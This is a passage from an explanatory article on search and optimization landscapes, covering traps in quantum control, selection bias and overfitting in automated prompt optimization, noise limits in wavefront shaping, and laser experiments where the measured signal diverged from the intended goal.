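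The even spacing produces a true trap if the two allowed transitions are also equally strong. The atom is then no longer controllable, because a pulse can only rotate it as if it were a single spinning object. Let *s* run from 0 for no rotation to 1 for a complete transfer to the best level. With the same scores as before,

*J* = 0.5(1 − *s*)² + *s*².

The score starts at 0.5, falls to 0.33 at *s* = 1/3, and then climbs to 1, so every path from the start to the maximum has to pass through lower scores.

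*Diverse Efficiency of Observable Optimization for Four-Level Quantum Systems with Higher-Order Traps* (Pechen and Volkov, 2026) reports simulated gradient searches that started at various distances from zero field in two four-level systems. In both systems, the gain appears only at the sixth power of *f*. In one, the success rate rose sharply to 100% once the starting pulse was far enough from zero. In the other, it rose much more slowly and by less, and fell slightly in places. The power of *f* at which the gain appears is therefore a poor guide to how hard a search will be.

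### A disputed proof that traps are rare

Russell, Rabitz and Wu (2016), in *Quantum Control Landscapes are Almost Always Trap Free*, tried to show that singular points almost never matter. They began with a hypothetical system in which the experimenter controls every element of the Hamiltonian at every moment. They argued that local surjectivity holds everywhere there, then fixed the variables one at a time until only realistic controls remained. They used a theorem from geometry to conclude that each step creates singular critical points only for exceptional fixed values, which a random choice has zero probability of hitting. They also searched 100 random four-level systems for such points and found none.

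In 2018, Zhdanov argued in *Comment on "Control landscapes are almost always trap free"* that the proof contains two mistakes. It assumes that the controls have an upper limit but overlooks what happens at that limit, where a control can only go down. Zhdanov gave a two-level system in which setting every control to its maximum is a trap. The other mistake is in the step-by-step fixing of variables. Apart from a constant factor, Zhdanov's counterexample is

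*J* = *x*³ − *x* cos *v* + tan(*v*/2),

where *x* can be any number and *v* lies between −90° and 90°. With both variables free, the function has no traps. If *v* is fixed at 0, it becomes *x*³ − *x*, which has a local peak of about 0.38 at *x* = −0.58 although it rises without limit for large *x*. Fixing *v* at any other value inside the range also creates a trap, so the trouble isn't confined to exceptional values.

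This function doesn't describe a quantum system, so it refutes the method of proof but leaves open whether traps are rare. Russell, Wu and Rabitz replied the same year, and Zhdanov dismissed their reply as misleading. Volkov and colleagues write that the absence of traps has been rigorously proved only for two-level systems. They also note that some systems with four or more levels have true traps when the pulse is short but not when it is longer.

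Even a correct proof that traps are "almost always" absent might not apply to real atoms, because they aren't random choices and symmetry often makes a transition strictly forbidden. Russell, Rabitz and Wu reply that small imperfections in a real experiment would very likely remove any trap. They may be right, but a tiny imperfection could leave an uphill slope too slight to measure.

### Limits that create traps in the laboratory

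However that dispute is settled, no laboratory meets the assumption of unrestricted pulses. A laser has a limited range of colours and a maximum energy, and a shaper has a fixed number of pixels. Such limits can create traps that would not otherwise exist. With Zhdanov's function, an experimenter who could vary only *x* would get stuck at −0.58, while one who could also raise *v* would keep climbing.

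Chakrabarti and Rabitz (2007), in *Quantum Control Landscapes*, warn that restricting the form of the pulse generally adds artificial structure of this kind. Rabitz, Ho and colleagues attribute the traps in one published set of simulations to too short a control time, and say that lengthening it removes them. Russell and Rabitz (2016), in *Common Foundations of Optimal Control Across the Sciences*, say that a cap on the pulse's total energy can also create traps, though nobody knows the exact conditions. An experimenter who suspects a trap can therefore relax one limit, restart from the stuck pulse and see whether the score rises. If the equipment doesn't allow the limit to be relaxed, an artificial trap stops the search just as a real one would.

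Direct laboratory evidence is limited. Chakrabarti and Rabitz describe an experiment in which Roslund and Rabitz measured the landscape for frequency-doubled light at random settings, interpolated between the measurements, followed 1,500 uphill paths from random starting points and found no traps. But frequency doubling in a crystal is much simpler than breaking up a molecule. In *Singularities of Quantum Control Landscapes* (2012), Wu, Dominy and colleagues expect that, for complex systems, limits on the controls usually keep the final score below the true maximum, even when the search is efficient.

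### Why prompts have no comparable theorem

*Control landscapes for a class of non-linear dynamical systems* (Russell, Vuglar and Rabitz, 2017) extends the trap-free argument beyond quantum mechanics to other systems that obey smooth equations of motion. The argument still requires inputs that vary smoothly, and text doesn't. Prompts change in discrete steps, so the landscape has no slope at a given prompt, and which prompts count as its neighbours depends on which edits the search can make.

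Whether a prompt is a trap depends on the search procedure. Suppose a prompt scores 70%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowers the score to 60%, because the scoring program then misses some of the answers. Asking for the answer on the last line does not change the score by itself, but the two changes together raise it to 80%. A search that makes one edit at a time and accepts only improvements is stuck at 70%. If it also accepts ties, it can add the last-line rule first and the reasoning afterwards. A language model that rewrites the whole prompt might make both changes at once.

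Zhu and colleagues argue that prompts with similar meanings perform similarly, which suggests that prompt landscapes have gentle slopes, but the formatting effects they cite suggest sudden drops. Agrawal and colleagues' searches did worse when they always edited the current best prompt than when they used the Pareto rule. Many of the searches that always edited the best prompt therefore probably stopped short of the best one the revising model could have written.

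Results can also vary widely between runs. In Shelar and Desell's red-teaming experiment, even ten runs per version were too few to tell some versions apart, and many of one version's top results came from the same starting question. There is less evidence for ordinary prompt optimization, because single runs like Chen's can't show how much the results of another search would differ.

Under the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, all search methods that never repeat a trial do equally well when averaged over every possible assignment of scores to a finite set of candidates. For example, if three candidates, A, B and C, can each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible landscapes. If A turns out to score 0, four landscapes remain. B and C each score 1 in two of them, so no rule for choosing between B and C can beat a coin toss. Without assumptions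 about the landscape, even a long run of poor scores provides no information about the untested candidates.

The theorem gives equal weight to every landscape, and in nearly all of them the scores are random, so almost identical pulses have unrelated scores. Real pulses and prompts aren't like that, so one method can do better than another on them. Its advantage has to come from suiting the problem, as when a language model knows which instructions tend to help. The theorem also counts only trials, so it doesn't cover differences in how much computing each method needs.

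In a paper subtitled "evidence of a free lunch", Russell and Rabitz argue that landscapes in chemistry and biological evolution are also largely free of traps. Their main evidence is that searches succeed after testing a tiny fraction of the possibilities. This is good evidence that the landscapes have useful structure, but weaker evidence that they have no traps, because a search can reach a good yield while stuck in a trap, and nobody can tell without knowing the best possible yield.

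### Finding out why a curve is flat

To know that a search has reached the best score, the experimenter needs a ceiling established independently of the search. For example, accuracy can't exceed 100%, and Vellekoop's formula predicts the average best intensity. A search that scores at the ceiling has reached the best score, apart from measurement error. For most fragment ratios and judge ratings, though, nobody knows the best attainable score.

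In a trap, the algorithm still proposes varied candidates, but those it can reach score lower than the current best. A simple test for a trap is to start again from very different inputs. If a fraction *r* of starting points leads to the best score, the chance that *k* independent runs all miss it is (1 − *r*)ᵏ. With *r* = 0.3, five runs would all miss it 17% of the time. Agreement between runs is even less informative if they all began with the same prompt, because they may have stopped in the same trap.

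An exhausted proposer, by contrast, produces candidates that hardly differ. In a genetic algorithm, crossover between two identical pulses returns the same pulse, so only mutation can add anything new. A language model may keep rewording the same advice. The developer can keep the best prompt and have a different model revise it, or give the same model other failures to work from. If the score soon rises, the prompt could still be improved and the old proposals were the problem. For text, the difference between an exhausted proposer and a trap is partly a matter of definition, since the proposer determines which edits the search can try.

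Flat stretches also occur by chance. If each prompt is an independent draw, as in Chen's plain procedure, and there are no ties or noise, the best of 40 prompts is as likely to be among the first 20 as among the last 20. Half of all such searches will therefore show no progress in their second half, however many better prompts the model could still write. After *n* prompts, the chance that the next one beats all the earlier ones is 1/(*n* + 1), or 5% after 19. A sensible stopping rule for this procedure would therefore allow more prompts without improvement as the search goes on.

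### Many inputs with the same score

A score can settle while the input keeps changing. The inputs with the same score form a *level set*, like a contour line on a map. Some of these inputs differ only trivially. In wavefront shaping, for example, adding the same phase to every segment rotates all their contributions to the field by the same angle and leaves the intensity unchanged.

Successful pulses can also differ substantially. Ignoring overall phase, four numbers specify the state of a three-level atom, so reaching a chosen final state imposes four conditions on the pulse. With 128 free phases and no singular point, the successful pulses form a 124-dimensional family. Brif and colleagues describe experiments by Roslund and others that mapped level sets, or sets of pulses with the same score, for two-photon absorption in a molecule and frequency doubling in a crystal. The sets were continuous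 closed surfaces, and pulses on the same surface produced their shared score through different patterns of interference.

The shape of a single winning pulse is weak evidence about how the pulse works, because some of its features may be accidents of the search. For example, the four pulse-compression runs by Wysowska and colleagues ended with settings that differed in their details. Features that recur in many winners from independent runs are more likely to matter.

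An experimenter can also choose among the inputs in a level set, which all score the same. Brif and colleagues describe algorithms that move along a level set while improving another property, such as the pulse's energy or its tolerance of laser noise. A prompt developer can similarly look for a shorter prompt with the same accuracy.

The inputs can also settle before the score reaches its best value. A genetic algorithm's population may become nearly uniform in a trap because copies of one pulse have replaced the others. Uniform candidates therefore show that the search has stopped exploring, which can happen anywhere on the landscape.

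Prompts with equal scores can produce different behaviour. If two prompts each lead to correct answers on 70 of the same 100 questions, those 70 may be the same for both, or the results may differ on as many as 60 questions. A developer who replaces one prompt with the other because the scores match could break answers that users rely on, so the results are worth comparing question by question.

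## Noise, small samples and overfitting

The winning candidate's score in a search can also overstate its true performance, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favours candidates that scored well partly by luck. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

### The luckiest of a thousand prompts

Suppose a developer tries 1,000 prompts, each on its own 200 questions, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 70%. The standard error of one score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points, so most scores fall between 64% and 76%. But the highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard errors above the mean. The top prompt will therefore score about 80%, roughly ten points above its true accuracy, even though it is no better than the others.

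The overstatement grows slowly with the number of prompts and shrinks with the square root of the number of questions:

| Equally good prompts tried | Overstatement with 200 questions each | With 800 questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3 points | 1.7 points |
| 20 | 6.1 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 10.5 | 5.3 |

Real prompts differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate how large that part is. If true accuracies vary with standard deviation *s*, and independent measurement errors with standard deviation *e*, the genuine share of the winner's lead over the average is

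*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²).

If *s* is also 3.2 points in the example, the best of 1,000 prompts will score about 85% and have a true accuracy of about 77%. The search has found a much better prompt, but its score is about seven points too high.

The bias can occur even with a single candidate. Suppose a revision makes a prompt 3 points worse and the comparison has a standard error of 3 points. A loop that accepts any measured improvement will accept this revision 16% of the time, and when it does, the measured gain will average 1.6 points.

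### Shared questions and similar prompts

Developers usually score all their prompts on the same questions. If those questions happen to be easy, the scores overstate how well every prompt performs, but no prompt gains an advantage. Luck can put one prompt ahead of another only on questions where their results differ.

If two prompts are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, one will be right and the other wrong on 42% of questions. For similar prompts, that figure might be only 10%. On a 200-question test, the part of the sampling error that similar prompts don't share then has a standard error of √(0.05/200), or 1.6 points, where 0.05 is half the rate of disagreement. This makes the best score among 1,000 such prompts about 5 points too high, compared with 10 if their mistakes were independent. The sampling error they share, which has a standard error of about 2.8 points,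 still raises or lowers all their scores together.

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 image classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. They offer this similarity as one reason why researchers could reuse ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, for years with little sign of overfitting.

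A *generalization bound* limits how far any score can stray from its true value. For one candidate chosen in advance, and a score between 0 and 1 on each of *n* independent questions, the chance of an error of ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). With *k* candidates, the chance that at least one goes that far wrong is at most *k* times as large. Setting this total equal to δ and solving for ε gives the finite-class bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, every score is within

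ε = √( ln(2*k*/δ) / (2*n*) )

of its true value. For 1,000 prompts, 200 questions and δ = 5%, that is 16 points. It exceeds the average overstatement of 10 because it covers all but the unluckiest 5% of cases and makes no assumption about how the prompts' errors are related. Bringing it down to 5 points takes about 2,100 questions, or 2,600 for 10,000 prompts.

The formula requires the developer to fix the list of candidates before using the questions. A closed loop breaks this condition because earlier scores shape later candidates. Mania and colleagues note that an adaptive strategy can push the error to the order of √(*k*/*n*), which sets no useful limit for 1,000 prompts and 200 questions. Ordinary searches probably stay far from that worst case, but ImageNet's good record is weak reassurance for prompts because its validation set has 50,000 images, while prompt optimizers often use fewer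 than a hundred questions.

### Loops that reuse a small set

Hu and Tang measured the overstatement directly. Small Qwen models wrote four revisions of their own instructions in each generation, scored them on a fixed set of questions, and kept the best if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang then tested the final instructions on 600 questions the loop had never used. The loop's own score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions in the fixed set and 1 to 5 points too high with 256, depending on the model and task.

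They also tested GEPA. After 1,000 evaluations with 16 validation questions, its validation scores gave a very flattering picture:

| Task | Gain on the 16 validation questions | Gain on 600 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Sorting bank customers' requests | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| School mathematics | 6.2 | −0.9 |

GEPA's published gains come from separate test sets, so these figures don't undermine them. GEPA's real gains were about the same with 256 validation questions as with the small set, because each full evaluation on the larger set used so much of the budget that the search found only three candidates. In MIPROv2, which chooses from a fixed pool of instructions, the larger set raised the real gain on the first task from 5.8 to 11.4 points. A small set therefore reliably distorts measured progress, but it harms the search only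 when the extra candidates it allows don't make up for the less reliable choice among them.

A stricter rule that accepted only statistically significant improvements reduced the real gain on the question-sorting task by 7 and 12 points for the two model sizes. Hu and Tang suggest that a reused set may already make the loop less likely to accept revisions. If the current prompt has a true accuracy of 70% but scored 80% by luck, a revision with a true accuracy of 75% will usually lose to it. Their results are consistent with this explanation but don't rule out others.

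Another approach leaves the search unchanged and corrects the reported score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes SIREN, a method that estimates how well the whole tuning procedure performs on new data instead of reporting the winning candidate's own score.

### The noise limit in wavefront shaping

In laser loops, both the pulse shaper and the detector add noise. *Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* (2011) identifies the pulse shaper as the largest source of uncertainty, because the phases it produces differ slightly from those the algorithm requested. Detector noise is typically much smaller. It matters more in wavefront shaping, where there is a formula for how much it degrades the result.

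Yılmaz, Vos and Mosk (2013), in *Optimal control of light propagation through multiple-scattering media*, consider a segment-by-segment search like Vellekoop's. Noise with standard deviation σ shifts the apparent peak for each segment, which leaves a typical phase error of σ/*S* radians, where *S* is the amount by which the target intensity rises and falls around its average as the segment's phase changes. For small, unrelated errors, the enhancement η, which is the final intensity divided by the average intensity beforehand, is

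η = (π/4) *N* (1 − σ²/*S*²),

where *N* is the number of segments. Dividing the same beam into more segments weakens the signal from each one. *S* falls as 1/√*N*, while σ stays the same. The ratio *R* = *S*√*N*/σ therefore doesn't depend on *N*, and substituting it gives

η = (π/4) *N* (1 − *N*/*R*²).

The first *N* is the gain from finer control, and the bracket is the loss from setting each segment less accurately. The enhancement η is largest at *N* = *R*²/2, where it equals π*R*²/16. With *R*² = 2,000, the best number of segments is 1,000, which gives an enhancement of about 393. Using 500 or 1,500 segments gives about 295.

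At that maximum, though, the typical phase error is about 0.71 radians (40°), which strains the assumption of small errors. The formula also gives zero enhancement for 2,000 segments, which can't be right, because errors of 57° would still leave the segments partly aligned. We can therefore be more confident that extra segments eventually stop helping than about the number at which they stop, and the enhancement may level off there instead of falling. Yılmaz and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which it rose in proportion to *N* and then saturated.

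Raising *R* gets past the limit. Yılmaz and colleagues first made a rough focus with a few segments, which strengthened the interference signal for a second search with many more. As the rough focus got brighter, the camera's own noise mattered less and the final enhancement improved, until the rough focus was about ten times as bright as the original light. When it was brighter still, fluctuations in the laser's power began to lower the enhancement. Between these two brightness ranges, the limit was *shot noise*, the unavoidable randomness in counting individual photons. The best enhancement was then π/4 times the average number of photoelectrons the camera detected per speckle spot before optimization, so the example above corresponds to 500 photoelectrons.

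With a fixed number of measurements, a noisy experiment can do better with more segments, even though each is measured at fewer phases. In *Noise-tolerant wavefront shaping in a Hadamard basis*, Mastiani and Vellekoop (2021) compared ways of dividing 384 measurements between segments and phases. For most methods and light levels, measuring about 128 segments at three phases each worked better than measuring half as many at six phases or a quarter as many at twelve. The exception was the segment-by-segment search in very dim light, which did slightly better with fewer segments and more phases. A stronger signal also helped. Their method varies about half the beam at a time and uses the other half as a reference, which produces much stronger interference than varying one segment.

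Reducing noise involves trade-offs. *Practical considerations for high-fidelity wavefront shaping experiments* (2024) explains that collecting light over a larger area gives a steadier score but spreads the enhancement over several targets. Averaging for longer gives the sample more time to change. In *Nonlocal wavefront shaping through complex media* (2026), the score was a correlation between pairs of photons, which took millions of camera frames to estimate. The 300 steps took 12 days, and the enhancement fell short of theory mainly because the correlations were noisy and the sample was hard to keep stable for that long.

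In all these experiments, the search fits noise because it has to set many variables from weak signals, and more light would fix that. A prompt search can also overfit because it uses too few questions to represent the task. This can happen even if the model always gives the same answer to the same question, in which case repeating the same fifty questions would add no information.

### Questions lost as well as gained

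In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) tracked individual questions while GPT-5 revised prompts for two smaller OpenAI models over at most three rounds. GPT-5 received the failures and successes on one set of questions. From the second round, it also received a report on which questions its last edit had fixed or broken, in that set and in the validation set. Of 19 runs, 17 returned an edited prompt. These prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the validation questions and 5.2 on unseen test questions.

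About a third of the apparent gain therefore failed to carry over, after no more than three revisions per run. In 12 runs, the validation score rose, and in three of those the test score fell, each time by one question. Behind small net changes were much larger movements:

| Task and model | Validation change | Test change | Test questions fixed | Test questions broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing private details, GPT-4.1 mini | +23.3 | +26.3 | 10 | 0 |
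| Following exact instructions, GPT-4.1 mini | +14.3 | +23.8 | 12 | 2 |
| Recognizing hearsay evidence, GPT-4.1 mini | +20.0 | +2.0 | 7 | 6 |
| Recognizing hearsay evidence, GPT-4o-mini | +12.0 | −2.0 | 8 | 9 |
| Six exam subjects, GPT-4o-mini | +5.5 | +2.0 | 31 | 23 |
| Competition mathematics, GPT-4.1 mini | +6.2 | −3.3 | 3 | 4 |

In the hearsay test with GPT-4o-mini, the edited prompt changed the result on 17 of 49 questions, fixing eight and breaking nine. Only changed results help determine which prompt is better, and when *c* of *n* results change with a small net difference, the standard error of that difference is roughly √*c*/*n*. Here the standard error is over 8 percentage points and the net loss is about 2, so the test can't show whether the edit helped or hurt in general. A company making this edit would still have broken nine cases that previously worked.

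Some changes in results would have happened without any edit to the prompt. Mitra and Mahmud ran the same prompt twice on GPT-4o-mini at the setting meant to minimize randomness, and the model solved four of 30 competition problems the first time and three the second. In a comparable check on following instructions, rerunning an unchanged prompt changed one result out of 42, while editing the prompt changed ten, so the edit probably caused most of those ten changes.

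A follow-up on the hearsay task gave clearer evidence of overfitting. Mitra and Mahmud ran the search five times with the report on fixed and broken questions and five times without it. Validation accuracy rose by an average of 4.8 points with the report and 2.4 without it, but test accuracy fell by 5.3 and 5.7 points, respectively. The report reduced the number of working-set questions that changed in each round from 5.2 to 3.1, but it did not make the prompts better on new questions.

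Selection isn't the only cause here, because GPT-5 also read the questions, and an optimizer that reads the examples can write rules for them into the prompt. In another test, Mitra and Mahmud gave an earlier version of their optimizer 64 test questions as feedback, and accuracy on those questions reached 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when they were withheld. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) argues that a separate evaluation set is needed to remove the bias from choosing a prompt, not to stop the model from learning the examples. That is right for a researcher choosing among handwritten prompts, but not for an optimizer that reads the examples.

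### Rules that fit only the examples

In *TextReg*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) study what happens as narrow rules accumulate in a prompt. For a task that involves counting objects, a broad rule might be to list every item before giving the total, while a narrow one might be to count tomatoes as vegetables. Each narrow rule may fix a real failure, but a prompt full of them becomes long and can do worse when the task changes. Similarly, some winning laser pulses have surplus features, as *Extracting quantum dynamics from genetic learning algorithms through principal control analysis* also notes.

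Fu and colleagues define the *representational inefficiency* of a prompt as

inefficiency = number of tokens × (1 − average scope),

where a rule's scope runs from 0 to 1 and measures how relevant the rule is, on average, across the inputs the prompt should handle. A 100-token prompt with an average scope of 0.8 has an inefficiency of 20. If it grows to 300 tokens and its average scope falls to 0.4, the figure becomes 180. Nobody can measure scope exactly, so the formula serves as a statement of what to avoid, and the method never calculates it.

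TextReg adds three steps to a search that edits prompts according to written criticism. A language model first classifies each criticism as a general rule, a fix for particular cases or a matter of style, and keeps only the general rules. It consults a record of earlier rules, since a correction that keeps recurring is more likely to be general. After each rewrite, the method checks whether the prompt has grown by more than 20%, and a model judges whether its rules have become narrower. If either has happened, a model writes advice to shorten or generalize the prompt. The next rewrite follows this advice as far as it can without dropping the corrections the task needs.

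The main tests used logic puzzles and puzzles about swapped objects. Fu and colleagues optimized the prompts on versions with three objects, using 36 training examples, then tested them on versions with five or seven. The table compares TextReg with TextGrad, the method it builds on, during the search. Accuracy is the average across two test models and both kinds of puzzle, in the versions with seven objects.

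| Step | TextGrad: tokens | TextGrad: accuracy | TextReg: tokens | TextReg: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 42.0% | 41 | 42.0% |
| 3 | 246 | 43.0% | 135 | 47.5% |
| 6 | 264 | 42.3% | 139 | 48.6% |
| 9 | 289 | 43.2% | 152 | 48.1% |
| 12 | 351 | 39.8% | 160 | 47.0% |

TextGrad's prompt grew to more than eight times its original length and scored slightly worse on the harder puzzles than it had at the start. Length alone doesn't explain the difference, because a third method, REVOLVE, ended with a shorter prompt than TextReg (131 tokens) but reached only 43.9%. On the original three-object puzzles, TextGrad beat TextReg by 0.7 points on logic and 3.8 on swapped objects. TextReg is therefore slightly less accurate on the familiar task but more accurate on the harder ones.

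Two further checks reduce TextReg's advantage. TextReg makes about twice as many calls to the revising model as TextGrad. When Fu and colleagues gave TextGrad a similar number, TextReg's lead on swapped objects fell from 9.0 to 5.4 points with five objects, and from 6.4 to 0.5 with seven. In the main tests, the prompts also had to work on models other than the one used in the search. On the seven-object version, TextGrad's prompts scored 38.0% with Llama 3 when the search had used a Qwen model, but 47.6% when the search had also used Llama 3. This suggests that much of the apparent overfitting to easy puzzles was due to overfitting to the model used in the search.

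### Guarantees for short, likely prompts

The finite-class bound is useless for free text. Putting the roughly 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts into the formula, with 200 questions, gives an error of up to 74 points. A more flexible bound gives different prompts different allowances. Before using the questions, the developer assigns each prompt *p* a probability *P*(*p*), called the prior. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prompt then satisfies

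*J*(*p*) ≥ *Ĵ*(*p*) − √( (ln(1/*P*(*p*)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2*n*) ),

where *Ĵ*(*p*) is its measured accuracy and *J*(*p*) its true accuracy. A prompt that was likely in advance pays a small penalty, and an unlikely one pays a large penalty. A language model can supply the prior, because it assigns a probability to any text.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, used a related bound from the PAC-Bayes family. Earlier work had obtained informative bounds for prompts from thousands of examples, and they wanted to get one from a few hundred. They told the prior model that the prompt was for detecting hate speech, which made sensible prompts far more likely. They then searched for the prompt with the best guarantee instead of the highest accuracy. The search returned "Is this hate speech?", which had a guaranteed error of at most 46.8% at 90% confidence and an error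 of 11.2% on test data.

Many bounds in machine learning are *vacuous*, meaning that they allow an error of 100% or more. A bound of 46.8% is not vacuous, but it is hardly better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no task, and Madras and colleagues say it is not yet low enough to be useful. A bound this low also requires examples drawn independently from the same source as later inputs, a prior chosen without the examples used for scoring, and a prompt that the prior makes likely. The guarantee no longer applies if the source of the inputs changes.

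New examples work much better for checking one finished prompt. With 200 examples not used in the search, the ordinary formula for a single candidate gives 90% confidence that the true error is at most 7.6 points above the measured one. The PAC-Bayes result is useful because it helps explain why short, natural prompts can generalize from little data. When the search maximized accuracy alone, it returned a much longer question listing religion, ethnicity and other characteristics. That prompt had a lower training error than the shorter one (8.7% against 13.1%) but a higher test error (14.1% against 11.2%). The confidence intervals for the test errors overlap, so that difference could be due to chance.

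### Matching the remedy to the cause

Repeated trials reduce measurement noise. For lasers that is often enough, since averaging more shots brings the score closer to its true value until the sample or apparatus drifts. With prompts, repetition reduces only the randomness of the replies. If a developer asks *n* questions *m* times each, the variance of the score is

*V*(questions)/*n* + *V*(replies)/(*nm*).

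Suppose the variance is 0.15 between questions and 0.06 between repeated answers to the same question. Asking 50 questions once each gives a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. Asking each question four times lowers it to 5.7, while using the same 200 calls on 200 different questions lowers it to 3.2. The written criticism that guides revisions is also noisy, and repetition can help there. Davari and colleagues found that merging several critiques reduced the standard deviation between runs from 4.9 to 3.2 points on a task about geometric shapes.

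Using more fresh examples makes selection more reliable, and drawing a new set each round keeps a prompt's lucky score from carrying over into later comparisons. It is less certain that this improves the final prompt. When Hu and Tang drew new questions every generation in one setting, the final gain didn't improve, though they ran only three searches. Testing the final prompt on fresh examples held back from the search gives a fairer estimate of the gain but doesn't change the prompt. Examples from the same source can't show that a prompt will fail on harder puzzles or another model, and adding more of them doesn't correct errors in the scorer.

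Early stopping limits the number of candidates and the time narrow rules have to build up. It does little to reduce selection bias. In the first example, stopping after 100 equally good prompts instead of 1,000 lowers the overstatement only from 10.5 to 8.1 points. Early stopping is more useful when later revisions mostly do harm. Hu and Tang found that, with a newer Qwen model starting from a one-sentence prompt, the first generation delivered at least 90% of the final gain. The developer needs separate questions to choose the stopping point, but checking them after every round gradually turns them into another selection set.

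Shorter prompts leave less room for rules that fit only the examples. But shortening doesn't fix noisy replies or an unrepresentative set of questions, and it can remove useful instructions. When Fu and colleagues added a simple length penalty to TextGrad, accuracy rose by 1 to 5 points on the four kinds of harder puzzle, less than with TextReg in each case. A developer shortening a prompt by hand can remove one rule at a time and test the result on new questions, including some harder than those used in the search.

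## Laser experiments in which the signal and the goal came apart

Averaging and fresh trials guard against luck, but they can't show that a detector is measuring the wrong thing. Critics have objected to several well-known laser results. Some argued that the signal didn't measure what the experimenters wanted to control, in which case the search may not have reached its goal. Others accepted the signal but argued that it rose for a simpler reason, usually a change in the pulse's length or intensity. In that case the pulse still works, but the original explanation may mislead anyone who designs the next experiment around it.

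### Choosing between two vibrations in methanol

In methanol, the hydrogen atoms attached to the carbon can move in and out together or out of step. Pearson and colleagues tried to excite one of these vibrations without the other. Their signal came from *Raman scattering*, in which a molecule takes in a laser photon, emits a photon of lower energy and keeps the difference as vibration. The emitted light, called Stokes light, has a slightly different colour for each vibration, so its spectrum has two peaks. If every Stokes photon leaves behind one vibrating molecule, the size of each peak shows how many molecules are vibrating that way.

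The group focused pulses into 10 cm of liquid methanol and collected the light that came out in the forward direction. A typical score was

*s* = *N* × (average signal inside the wanted peak) − (average signal elsewhere),

where trial and error showed that *N* = 2 or 3 worked well. The genetic algorithm found pulses that produced both peaks clearly, either peak on its own, or almost no light at either colour.

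Like Raman scattering, *self-phase modulation* can put light into this part of the spectrum. Intense light changes a liquid's refractive index, which broadens the pulse's own range of colours. This effect had swamped the Raman signal when the group tried carbon tetrachloride, so they next chose methanol, whose Stokes light lies much further from the laser's colour. Even so, they warned that the spectrum contained "some misleading information" that the score had to filter out.

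Pearson and colleagues also tested whether light from self-phase modulation was seeding one of the peaks. They mixed ordinary benzene with benzene containing heavy hydrogen, so that two similar vibrations belonged to different molecules. Seeding should still work in such a mixture, but a coupling between two vibrations of the same molecule can't. The algorithm could select the ordinary benzene's peak but not the heavy benzene's. They took this as a failure of control, and so as evidence that the methanol pulses worked through a coupling inside each molecule. The evidence is indirect, since one of the two selections succeeded.

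Pearson and Bucksbaum, in *Control of Raman lasing in the non-impulsive regime*, looked more closely at the winning pulses. "Non-impulsive" means that the pulse lasts much longer than one vibration, so it can't set the molecules moving with a single kick. In one group, each winning pulse had two parts whose frequencies differed by about 3.3 terahertz (trillion cycles per second), the same as the difference between the frequencies of the two vibrations. When they changed only the phase offset between the two parts, the light shifted from one Stokes peak to the other, though less completely than after a full search.

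They reproduced this swing with a model in which the laser light couples the two vibrations. They fitted two parameters to the data, one setting the size of the swing and the other its position, so the period was almost the only feature left to test the model. The period was similar in model and experiment, but the comparison was between modeled and measured energies of Stokes light, so the agreement provides no separate evidence about the molecules.

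Michael Spanner and Paul Brumer later argued that, in this regime, the peaks don't measure how much each vibration is excited, and that ordinary nonlinear optics explains the control. The two-part pulses have one possible mechanism for this. Two colours 3.3 terahertz apart make the light's intensity rise and fall 3.3 trillion times a second, and the refractive index rises and falls with it. This shifts some of the light passing through by 3.3 terahertz, which is the gap between the Stokes peaks. Light could therefore move from one peak to the other without changing how many molecules vibrate in each way.

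If Spanner and Brumer are right, the algorithm did control the spectrum of the light, but its score was the wrong one for exciting a chosen vibration. Settling the question would require measuring separately how many molecules were vibrating, for example with a second, weaker pulse.

### Breaking molecules with intense pulses

Intensity and duration are more common rival explanations. When Pearson and colleagues controlled the ionization of sodium molecules, the best pulse for breaking the molecules was short and intense, while the best pulse for ionizing them without breaking them was long and weak. The balance between the two outcomes also shifted when the group changed only the energy of an unshaped pulse. The score measured what the group wanted, but intensity could account for much of the control.

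In 2001, Robert Levis and colleagues, including Rabitz, reported more specific control in larger molecules. Their closed loop, using light of about 10¹³ watts per square centimetre, favoured chosen fragments of acetone and trifluoroacetone and appeared to turn acetophenone into toluene. According to Brif and colleagues, such strong light shifts a molecule's energy levels during the pulse, allowing reactions that the laser's limited range of colours could not otherwise drive.

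Marcos Dantus's laboratory studied the same kind of breakup without a search algorithm. In *Control of Molecular Fragmentation Using Shaped Femtosecond Pulses*, Lozovoy, Zhu and colleagues (2008) tried about 10,000 preset pulse shapes and studied 16 compounds. The shapes included sweeps in colour, trains of pulses, on/off patterns and random phases. For most of the compounds, the relative yields of some fragments changed by a factor of ten or more. But once the group had measured how a molecule broke up under a simple sweep in colour, they could predict the result for almost any other shape from one number, the pulse's total second-harmonic signal.

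The researchers then searched for exceptions. They tested 537 on/off patterns on para-nitrotoluene, a ring-shaped molecule with a nitro group, and selected 128 whose second-harmonic signal and total ion yield matched within measurement error. Among these, the ratio of a heavy fragment to a light one still varied almost twofold, but the ratios followed the bell curve that measurement noise alone would produce. Choosing the pattern with the highest ratio could therefore have made noise look like control.

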